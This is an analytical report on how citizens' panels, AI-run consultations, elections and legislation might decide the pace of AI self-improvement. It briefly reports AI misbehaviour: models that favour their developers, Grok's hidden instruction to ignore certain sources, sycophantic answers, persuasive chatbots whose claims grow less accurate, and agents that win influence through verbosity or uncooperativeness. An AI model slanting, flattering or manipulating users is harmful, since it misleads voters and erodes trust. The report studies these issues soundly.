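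The order of the speakers may also have mattered. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, noticed that many members' written answers in the final survey called for measures to help people living near the plants, although the learning materials had hardly mentioned the subject. An opponent of the reactors had raised it in a presentation just before the survey. Kim and Yim conclude that members gave too much weight to what they had heard last. That is plausible, but members may simply have found the argument persuasive. The opponents still lost the vote, so the last speaker's influence is clearer in members' written answers than in their votes.

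Research generally finds that elites cannot easily manipulate mini-publics through framing, according to a summary in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). The format also does not seem to push people towards one view of nuclear power. Matsui (2020) compared the Korean poll with one the Japanese government held in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in the Japanese poll.

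### What people learn and whether it lasts

The Korean poll had no control group, so events in the news could have caused some of the change. Other deliberative polls have surveyed a second random sample that did not deliberate, which lets researchers separate the effects of deliberation from those of the news or answering the same survey twice.

Participants usually learn something. Fishkin and Luskin report that average gains of around ten percentage points on factual questions are extremely common. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the share of participants who knew how the proposal would let the prime minister dismiss the president rose from 16% to 73%. In a more recent Korean panel on nuclear waste, the share of correct answers about energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim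 Storage and Disposal"*.

Opinions also shifted by a statistically significant amount on well over half of the policy questions that Fishkin and Luskin had asked by 2005, and the participants who knew the most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the change. This suggests that information caused the shifts, though people who pay close attention might both learn more and reconsider more. Opinions did not change appreciably in a Danish poll on the euro in 2000, presumably because the Danes had already held six referendums on European questions. Few people know as much about recursive self-improvement, so a panel on it would probably produce larger shifts.

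The largest controlled test up to that time took place in the United States in 2021. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports that 962 people discussed climate and energy online in 104 small groups, while 661 others only answered the surveys. The participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 proposals, mostly in favour of doing more about climate change. On many issues, support for climate action among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more, and Democrats became more willing to accept new nuclear plants. These changes narrowed the gap between the parties, while the control group's views hardly changed.

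The researchers contacted both groups again a year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections. Among people who called climate the most important issue for their vote, participants were 10% more likely than the control group to want Democrats to control Congress. Among people who considered climate unimportant, participants were 23% less likely to want this. The discussions seem to have led people to vote more in line with their views on climate. The researchers found no such effect for crime or democracy, which the groups had not discussed.

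This is encouraging evidence of a lasting effect, but the researchers sorted people by how important they considered climate a year after the discussions, and the discussions may have changed that answer. The participants who still cared about climate may therefore not have been comparable with the people in the control group who did. The result is also about votes, so it is only indirect evidence that opinions on particular policies lasted.

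Critics of deliberation have long worried that confident, educated speakers will win the others over. Fishkin and Luskin found that people's social background had little to do with how much their opinions changed or in which direction. Groups also did not consistently drift towards the view most members held at the start; about half became more extreme in that direction. These results make domination by educated people look less likely, but they don't rule out domination by persuasive speakers, who can come from any background.

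To look more closely at what happens within the groups, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, first measured whether participants changed rank relative to one another, for example whether someone who had been more worried than her neighbour became less worried than him. If everyone had moved two points in the same direction, the order would have stayed the same. In two international polls run with the technology company Meta, the order changed more among participants than in the control group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other.

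In a third poll, the researchers used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions. Groups tended to move towards the position their speakers had supported, and so did members who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons or examples, but whether their points were new made no comparable difference. The study cannot prove that the reasons caused the change, but it suggests that speakers influence a group, and do so more when they justify what they say. It is therefore important that moderators share out speaking time. The online platform for these polls limited each turn to 45 seconds.

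Much of this evidence comes from Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, and his collaborators. They have published their designs and used control groups, but more tests by people with no stake in the method would make the findings more convincing.

### Why everyone else should accept the result

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a government that adopts a citizens' panel's conclusion asks everyone else to defer to people they did not choose and may disagree with. She calls this blind deference. A lottery makes the members resemble the public when they arrive, but the panel is meant to help them learn and change their minds, and by the end they no longer think as the public does. A better sample or a fairer moderator would not remove this difficulty.

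A Korean who wanted to abandon the reactors can't tell from the panel's result whether studying the evidence would have changed her mind, because 59.5% of the panel disagreed with her after studying it and 40.5% agreed. A panel can also differ widely from the public. In Australia, support for the republic rose by 16 points in the deliberative poll, but voters rejected it about two weeks later by 55% to 45%.

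Fishkin and colleagues answer that a panel shows what the whole public would think if it could deliberate under good conditions. That makes the panel's conclusion worth knowing, but people are not normally bound by what they would have thought, so the conclusion is easier to defend as advice than as a binding decision. Panel members can meet Lupia's two conditions for a good adviser, knowledge and shared interests, better than a company's executives or a campaign group. They have studied the question, and most of them own no shares in the companies concerned.

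Outsiders consider more than age and gender when judging whether panel members are like them. When Kalayci and colleagues asked Britons which of two imaginary candidates would represent them better, political alignment mattered much more than any demographic characteristic. Organisers could therefore report members' final opinions grouped by their starting opinions. The Korean woman would learn much more from how many of the reactors' initial opponents changed their minds, and why, than from the overall percentage.

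Lafont thinks mini-publics should contribute to public debate, for example by drawing attention to a neglected problem or challenging a majority opinion, but she objects to letting them decide in the public's place. In practice they rarely decide, since the great majority of panels in the OECD's collection were only advisory. On Lafont's view, a panel on AI self-improvement should report to voters or an elected legislature, which would then have to decide.

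### Why some panels changed decisions

Governments often act on panels' advice, at least where anyone has checked. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found data on implementation for 55 of the 282 cases the OECD had collected. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these 55 cases and none in 11%. But these cases may not be typical, because authorities that follow advice have more reason to keep records of it. In *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave*, Ryan, Parry and colleagues (2022) call for more attention to politics and failures in discussion of such panels.

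In both Cambridge and South Korea, those who set up the panel had the power to carry out its recommendation and urgently needed one, because the council had stopped the experiments and Moon had stopped construction. Both recommendations also gave the losing side something. Cambridge's critics got inspections and a ban on the most hazardous experiments, and South Korean opponents of nuclear power got a promise of no new reactors. In Britain, the government had promised only to consider the public's views alongside separate reviews of the science and economics, and nobody had said beforehand which results would lead to which decisions.

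It helps if a government promises in advance to act on a panel's proposals, but it may not keep that promise. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He then rejected some and weakened others. The members met again in early 2021 to grade the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

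Institutional support also depends on politics. Denmark's Board of Technology had a regular audience in parliament for a quarter-century, until it lost its state funding and became a private foundation in 2012.

Later governments can also undo a decision. After its 2012 poll, Japan's government announced a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost an election that December and its successor dropped the goal. Moon's successor abandoned his phase-out in 2022, and in January 2026 Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* predicted that two new reactors would go ahead. Voters had chosen the new governments, so these reversals were democratic too. A country that gives up reactors can build them later, but no later government could reverse a loss of control over self-improving AI.

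## Citizens' panels and AI-run consultations about AI

Since 2023, companies and universities have consulted several thousand people about AI, mostly about how chatbots and other products should behave. None of the consultations described here asked participants to choose how fast AI should improve, and no mini-public seems to have considered recursive self-improvement or superintelligence. Some organisers have begun to let AI models run parts of the process. That could make consultations faster and cheaper, but it may let a company's product influence what people think of the company.

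### What AI companies asked the public

Meta and Stanford University have held deliberative polls that Meta calls Community Forums. The first, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. The second, in 2023, was about AI chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in 166 small groups, and that each country also had a control group. The questions included which sources a chatbot should draw on, whether it should use past conversations, and whether people should be allowed to use it for romantic relationships.

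Participants finished with a more positive view of AI's impact, especially those who had known little about AI before. The published questions concern how chatbots behave rather than the pace of AI development, and the lab did not report that Meta changed any product as a result.

Also in 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways for the public to influence AI, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that the think tank Chatham House ran with the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. (The name refers to feeding the results of one discussion into the next, not to self-improving AI.) The project had 528 participants in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan. They used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and add their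 own.

When the organisers asked about priorities for governing AI, at least 70% of voters agreed with 307 of the 389 statements. People were more divided on the narrower question of whether an AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights should depend on local law and culture. On that question, 43 of 75 statements reached 70% agreement in Taiwan, but only two of 51 did in the youth group. People who agree that AI needs careful governance may therefore still disagree about a particular limit on it.

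Participants could have added statements about the pace of AI, but the organisers did not ask them to choose a pace. The organisers recruited through social media, newsletters and personal contacts, and about half of the international participants worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that no decision depended on the result, whereas vTaiwan's usual process can lead to legislation. OpenAI did take up the general idea of public consultation. In August 2025 it changed some of its rules for how its models should behave after consulting more than 1,000 people around the world, and it explained why it had rejected other suggestions.

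In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. The participants wrote 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles. They trained one model on this list and a similar model on Anthropic's own constitution.

About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, and the public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model with the public constitution showed less social bias and did equally well on language and mathematics. Anthropic then added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The change was small, but it is the clearest effect of any consultation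 described here, because an outsider can trace it from the public's votes to a product on sale. Participants had a say in what Claude should be like but not in how soon Anthropic should build its successor.

The Collective Intelligence Project also worked with OpenAI in 2023, inviting about 1,000 Americans to rank what mattered most to them in making AI safe. *From Clicks to Consensus* describes the assemblies with the two companies as discussions of what the public wants from AI. Ranking concerns is closer to the subject of self-improvement than choosing how a chatbot should behave, but it does not show how much delay people would accept to reduce a risk.

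In November 2025, Stanford and several companies held a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the companies as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest models, were not among them. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical or financial uses if users had safeguards, such as approving an action before the agent completed it. Executives praised the results, but neither they nor the lab named a product that would change. The questions were again about how agents should behave and where people should use them.

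### Panels on laws and national policy

A month earlier, Stanford had held a separate deliberation on Colorado's law on AI in decisions about consumers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop or use it. The law covers algorithms that make predictions about people, so the poll did not deal with generative AI or its pace. The Colorado group was too small to reliably distinguish a 60% majority from an even split. But the format would suit a bill on pacing, because participants judged the proposals in an actual law rather than general principles.

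EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland that chose its own subjects. The centre, part of a federal university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted lottery produced a panel of 40. Over two weekends in November 2025, the panel heard from experts and two members of parliament, narrowed eight groups of issues to five, and wrote 20 proposals. These include a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

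The members raised the speed of AI development themselves, although the organisers had not asked them to set a pace. Their preamble describes AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They concluded that politicians and society should act without delay, but did not ask developers to slow down. They also wanted to limit AI's ability to make decisions on its own. None of the 20 proposals directly addresses a loss of control over AI, although 63% of the 734 survey respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Perhaps the members thought other problems were more urgent, or that Switzerland could do little about a danger that comes mainly from American and Chinese laboratories.

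Members rated the organisers as highly neutral, but the centre's Marcel Salathé gave the main introduction to AI, and one of the panel's proposals asks for lasting research funding for institutions such as EPFL. The members may well have reached that view by themselves, since the survey had already found that people trusted universities far more than technology companies. A panel on self-improvement would still do better with an organiser who has nothing to gain from its advice. Members reported a more favourable view of AI after the panel than before it, but there was no control group to show whether the panel caused the change.

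The EPFL AI Center calls the proposals a basis for academic, institutional and political reflection. It plans to explore how to bring them into future debates. By February 2026 it had reported no commitment from the Swiss government to act on them.

### The question that panels have not considered

The nearest thing to a deliberation on superintelligence may be the survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Researchers asked the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026, both before and after the event, how large they thought the existential risk from AI was, how confident they were, and what priority it deserved. A book talk attracts people who are already interested, and they mostly listen. A change in their answers would show how people respond to a talk, but it would be much weaker evidence of what the public would decide after studying the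 options.

Several groups want to hold a proper deliberation. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a one-day event in spring 2026 for 99 stakeholders, rather than citizens chosen by lottery. The university says one of their main recommendations was that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. None of these proposals has yet produced a public judgement on self-improvement.

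The gap is understandable, because a company that pays for a consultation is more likely to ask about a chatbot it can adjust than about whether it should delay its next model. The subject also became urgent only recently, and a panel takes months to prepare. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises citizens' assemblies for depending on sponsors and organisers who select the experts and priorities, and for rarely managing to redefine the question they receive. If companies keep choosing the questions, the public may gain more say over details while the companies alone decide the pace of AI development.

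### How a model can run a consultation

In an AI-run consultation, participants write down their views or tell them to an interviewer. Software then groups similar views, a model drafts a summary or joint statement, and the participants vote on it or correct it. Each step can introduce different errors.

Polis groups people who vote alike, without using a language model, and looks for statements that have support in every group. One of its measures multiplies the shares of each group that agree. Ignoring a small correction for low numbers of votes, a statement accepted by all of one group and 30% of another scores 0.3 (1 × 0.3). A statement accepted by 60% of each group scores 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), so it ranks higher despite having lower average support. This helps organisers find compromises, but it could also favour a bland statement, such as "companies should take care", over a specific, enforceable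 limit.

The best-known system for drafting common statements is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2024. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the leading drafts. Members rank these drafts and criticise the winner. The system then revises it, and members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

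The election can find a statement that nearly everybody tolerates. Suppose five people discuss a strict limit on AI research (A), a short delay (B) and no limit (C). Two rank the options A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the last person ranks them B, A, C. B beats both A and C by three votes to two in one-to-one contests, so it wins even though it is only one person's first choice. But if the model wrongly predicts that the last person prefers A to B, A wins instead. The members' own votes can correct this mistake only if B is still among the drafts they see.

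Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The system also worked in seconds, while a human mediator took minutes. Its statements gave majority and minority views roughly proportional weight after the first round, but gave the minority more than its proportional share after the critiques. Language models may also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English.

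The Habermas Machine's larger limitation for a choice about self-improvement is that it works with the opinions people already have. If all five members wrongly believe that a pause would be easy to verify, their joint statement can repeat the error. Finding common ground would help with the value questions in a decision about pacing, but the group would still need experts and evidence.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that practitioners at a workshop thought AI less useful on topics where people want opposite things. Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, puts such issues to a direct vote. When the party uses AI to summarise what a citizen has said, it accepts the summary only after the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. An assembly could easily adopt this protection against a model's mistakes.

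Members of human assemblies also come to see themselves as a group through working together, and take responsibility for their proposals, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*. The French climate convention's members, for example, graded the government's response. When a model merges people's opinions instead, those people have never met, so nobody in particular is likely to complain if a government ignores the result.

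### Agents that stand in for citizens

A further step is to let an AI agent attend the discussion in a person's place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested this with 746 Americans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). The task was to divide a budget among four priorities, which for AI and privacy were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The other topics were biological research, cybersecurity, deepfakes, the economy and education. None of the six topics was about the pace of AI or self-improvement.

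Each person tried three methods. In one, an agent interviewed the person and argued for their views in a discussion with other agents. In another, the person joined a discussion with four agents. In the third, a single model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone. On a ten-point scale, people rated the discussion they joined 7.6, the discussion through an agent 6.9, and the single model 6.1.

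The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, emphasise that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, as measured by a questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, agents closed only about half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). Participants rated the agents' discussion almost as fair as their own, though none of them talked with another human during the experiment. Asked whether they would rather use an agent or talk with other people, participants were evenly split.

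The agents' instructions also affected who got their way. In about 6,000 simulated discussions with agents from Google's Gemini family, the final budget was 75% similar to what a client wanted when the client had an agent in the group and 69% similar when the client did not, a difference of about six percentage points. Each ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent told to write 100 words instead of five would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having an agent at all. Agents that were uncooperative or spoke later also had more influence. A campaign group could teach its supporters these tactics. Among the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

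An agent's influence also depended on its model. In a separate set of 5,947 discussions, agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents using any of four rival models, and agents using Mistral Large had less. If people brought their own agents to a debate on AI policy, those who could afford the best model might have an advantage.

All these discussions used invented people, whose opinions also came from a language model. Such simulations can help find faults before real people take part, but they are no evidence of what the public wants. Another test used simulated people and open-ended questions about swarms of agents. The agents representing these people agreed at the first opportunity, almost regardless of whom they represented, and 916 of 1,000 policies required human approval for some actions. Real citizens might have debated for longer which actions should require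 approval.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss private information that companies cannot share with ordinary people. An agent might read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report and argue on a citizen's behalf without revealing it. They have not tested this. The citizen would not learn what had persuaded her agent, so she could not check its reasoning or change her own mind. In the experiment, people's preferred budgets moved by 15.4 points when they joined the discussion themselves and by 13.9 when an agent took their place. The difference is small, but the budget decisions involved no secret evidence.

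### How much a conversation with AI changes people's minds

People can also ask a chatbot about AI policy outside a formal consultation, even the night before they vote. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared the effects of such conversations on opinion with those of deliberative polls. They reasoned that if people can accept a deliberative poll as a fair way to change minds, it can serve as a standard for chatbots, whichever direction opinions move.

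The experiment covered 65 proposals from four earlier Stanford polls, including Meta's forum on chatbots. Each of the 4,088 American participants gave their views on one group of proposals and then talked with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. Those who discussed the proposals talked for ten minutes on average, and about 44% of them felt that their views had changed.

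Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so merely talking to a chatbot does not explain the shift. The six models had very similar effects. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbots did not narrow it. One possible reason is that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, whereas a group includes people who disagree.

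This is fairly reassuring about chatbots that nobody has told to persuade. However, Hewitt and colleagues point out that two processes can move opinions the same way for different reasons. The method also needs an existing deliberative poll on the same subject. There is none on the pace of AI, so nobody can yet use the method to check how chatbots influence views on self-improvement.

Chatbots have larger effects when someone instructs them to persuade. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments that tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Models persuaded mainly by supplying large amounts of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference.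 Tailoring mattered more in a smaller 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. When GPT-4 had personal details about the listener, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of debates with a clear winner.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI models could persuade voters before real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential vote, a model instructed to support Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland in 2025 were around ten points. These figures probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because participants in such experiments agree to hold the conversation, while many voters would close the chat window.

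Even a modest slant could decide a close vote, though, because it would push everyone the same way. If 40% of voters asked a chatbot about a referendum on pacing and its slant made one in 20 of them switch sides, that would move 2% of the vote, enough to turn a 51% to 49% win into a defeat.

Chatbots can also help people learn. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that talking with one increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. For someone who would never open a 186-page risk report, a model that answers questions about it could remove much of the effort that makes it rational to stay uninformed.

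### When a developer's model explains the developer

Anthropic, which trained Claude, has a clear conflict of interest when a voter asks the model whether the law should slow the company down. Such a law would burden Anthropic, which also controls the training and instructions that had the most effect on persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments.

Developers' interests have already affected some models' answers. Esben Kran and colleagues tested models from five companies in 2025 and found that some favoured their own developers' products. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Users found it only because they could get Grok to reveal its instructions, and a preference acquired in training would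 be harder to detect.

The six models in DeliberationBench had similar effects, which is evidence against strong company-specific slants on the subjects it covered. They could still share a slant, because all six came from AI developers, and all developers have some interest in the public accepting AI. Devine and colleagues used Claude to summarise part of the discussion they ran for OpenAI. Using a rival's model was a sensible precaution against bias towards OpenAI, but it gave no protection against bias towards the AI industry.

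A slant would not necessarily favour less regulation. Amodei wants a legal speed limit, so a model that had absorbed his views might push voters towards one. Opponents of a limit would then have as much reason to complain as supporters would if the slant went the other way.

Models are easier to test for bias than human experts, who also have employers and opinions. A tester can put the same question to a model thousands of times, swap the names of the companies and compare the answers. Organisers could publish those tests along with the model's instructions and every conversation, but someone independent would have to do the checking. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival when the laboratories engage them and set the thresholds. The same objection applies to a developer that tests its own model for bias. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled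 Deliberative Democracy*, thinks that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation.

Until they have it, a panel on self-improvement could use AI for translation, transcripts and summaries that members approve, and rely on human experts from opposing sides to explain the dispute. It could also deliberate without AI, as the Swiss assembly did. That assembly's members went from their first meeting to 20 finished proposals in 16 days.

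## Elections, legislation and referendums

Voters can elect people who promise to change the law, and in a few countries they can change it themselves. But elections do not reliably turn public opinion into law. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared polls on 1,779 proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002 with what happened afterwards. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time. The views of well-off Americans predicted the outcome much better than those of average Americans, although other researchers later noted that middle-income and rich people had agreed on about nine proposals in ten.

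An opinion is more likely to become law if politicians believe that votes depend on it. Candidates also need to take different positions, because otherwise voters get the same policy whoever they elect. The winners then have to pass a law that lobbyists may try to weaken, and officials have to be able to enforce it.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026, and opposition to AI data centres helped shape some key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Pollsters disagree about how many votes depended on AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's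 most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

These results are compatible, because a voter can have several major reasons but only one main reason. A candidate could conclude that few people would change their vote over AI alone, but that an unpopular position on data centres might still lose votes.

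Voters had a more direct say in 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. According to Mills, they approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four Ohio towns banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts of power and five banned them altogether.

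A vote on data centres is a poor substitute for a vote on self-improvement. People worried mainly about electricity, water and noise, and a company that cannot build in one Ohio town can build elsewhere. Even a national limit would only partly slow self-improvement, since better software can speed up research on existing computers. Still, the pace of change may also have bothered people. At the panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were less angry about any particular use of AI than about a world that seemed to be speeding up and slipping out of their control.

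### Where the candidates differed

Texas voters had a real choice on data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the Democrat James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had urged him to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. However, Mills reports that Abbott had also become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

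Self-improvement hardly featured in the campaign. Six weeks before election day, Senator Bernie Sanders said that candidates had to start talking about superintelligence "now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). A poll shortly before the election found that more than half of voters opposed building superintelligence (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*), but voters could not express that view at the ballot box if their candidates took no position.

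The parties do not divide neatly on AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both oppose data centres. The Republican senator Jim Banks has asked federal agencies to evaluate AI that can improve itself without human oversight, according to Leodex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*, though he wants the testing to be voluntary. Agreement between the parties would make a law easier to pass, but it would also make it harder for voters to tell which candidate wanted a stricter law.

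### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their critics spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two networks:

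- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that it did not use the money for elections.

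Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten Bores but not his policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost, so spending alone did not decide the race.

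After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline" during the campaign, won the race.

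Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races in which cryptocurrency or AI super PACs had spent money and a result was known by the morning after the election. The side they supported lost nine of them. Most of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, so her figures are only indirect evidence about AI money. It was also a bad year for Republicans, and many of the losing candidates would probably have lost regardless of the spending.

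Campaign money can influence a law even if it changes few votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency PACs owe much of their power in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. A legislator who expects a vote for a speed limit to bring $8 million of hostile advertising may drop the idea before anyone spends a dollar. The losses in November should weaken that threat, though Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

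### What Congress has done

Much of the fighting in Congress over AI has been about whether states may regulate it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), Republicans tried on November 20, 2025 to add a similar override to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed. Congress left California and New York free to pass disclosure rules but set no limits of its own on self-improvement.

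Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data centre construction (Bernie Sanders’s Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), and on September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Congress had passed neither by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but 41 senators can usually block a bill, and Trump, who opposes a slowdown, can veto one. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. A law to slow AI research will therefore need considerable Republican support until at least January 2029.

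### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of other advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported. The pause would end once a federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

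*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is much broader than the one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which requires a system to significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A model that only matched an ordinary person at a wide range of office work might count under the sponsors' wording.

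The bill goes further by banning what it calls precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, explains that a precursor is any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for use only inside a company.

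Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that already exists. Sanders and Casar's own press release said that today's models can hack into computers in this way and can automate AI research. Lawyers could argue about whether METR's estimate of a doubled pace amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier, and OpenAI's agents already complete many research tasks alone.

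The objection is persuasive about the bill's wording. If the sponsors want to stop today's most capable systems permanently, the temporary pause is largely redundant, because the ban on precursors would already cover most of the same systems. If they want only to pause those systems, the definition of a precursor is too broad. Because of the word "possess", the bill could also apply to anyone who had downloaded a capable model published by its developer, not just to frontier developers.

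*Reason* adds that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Penalizing recklessness would be reasonable if the rule were clear, but a researcher might not know that a model had a forbidden trait until she had built and tested it.

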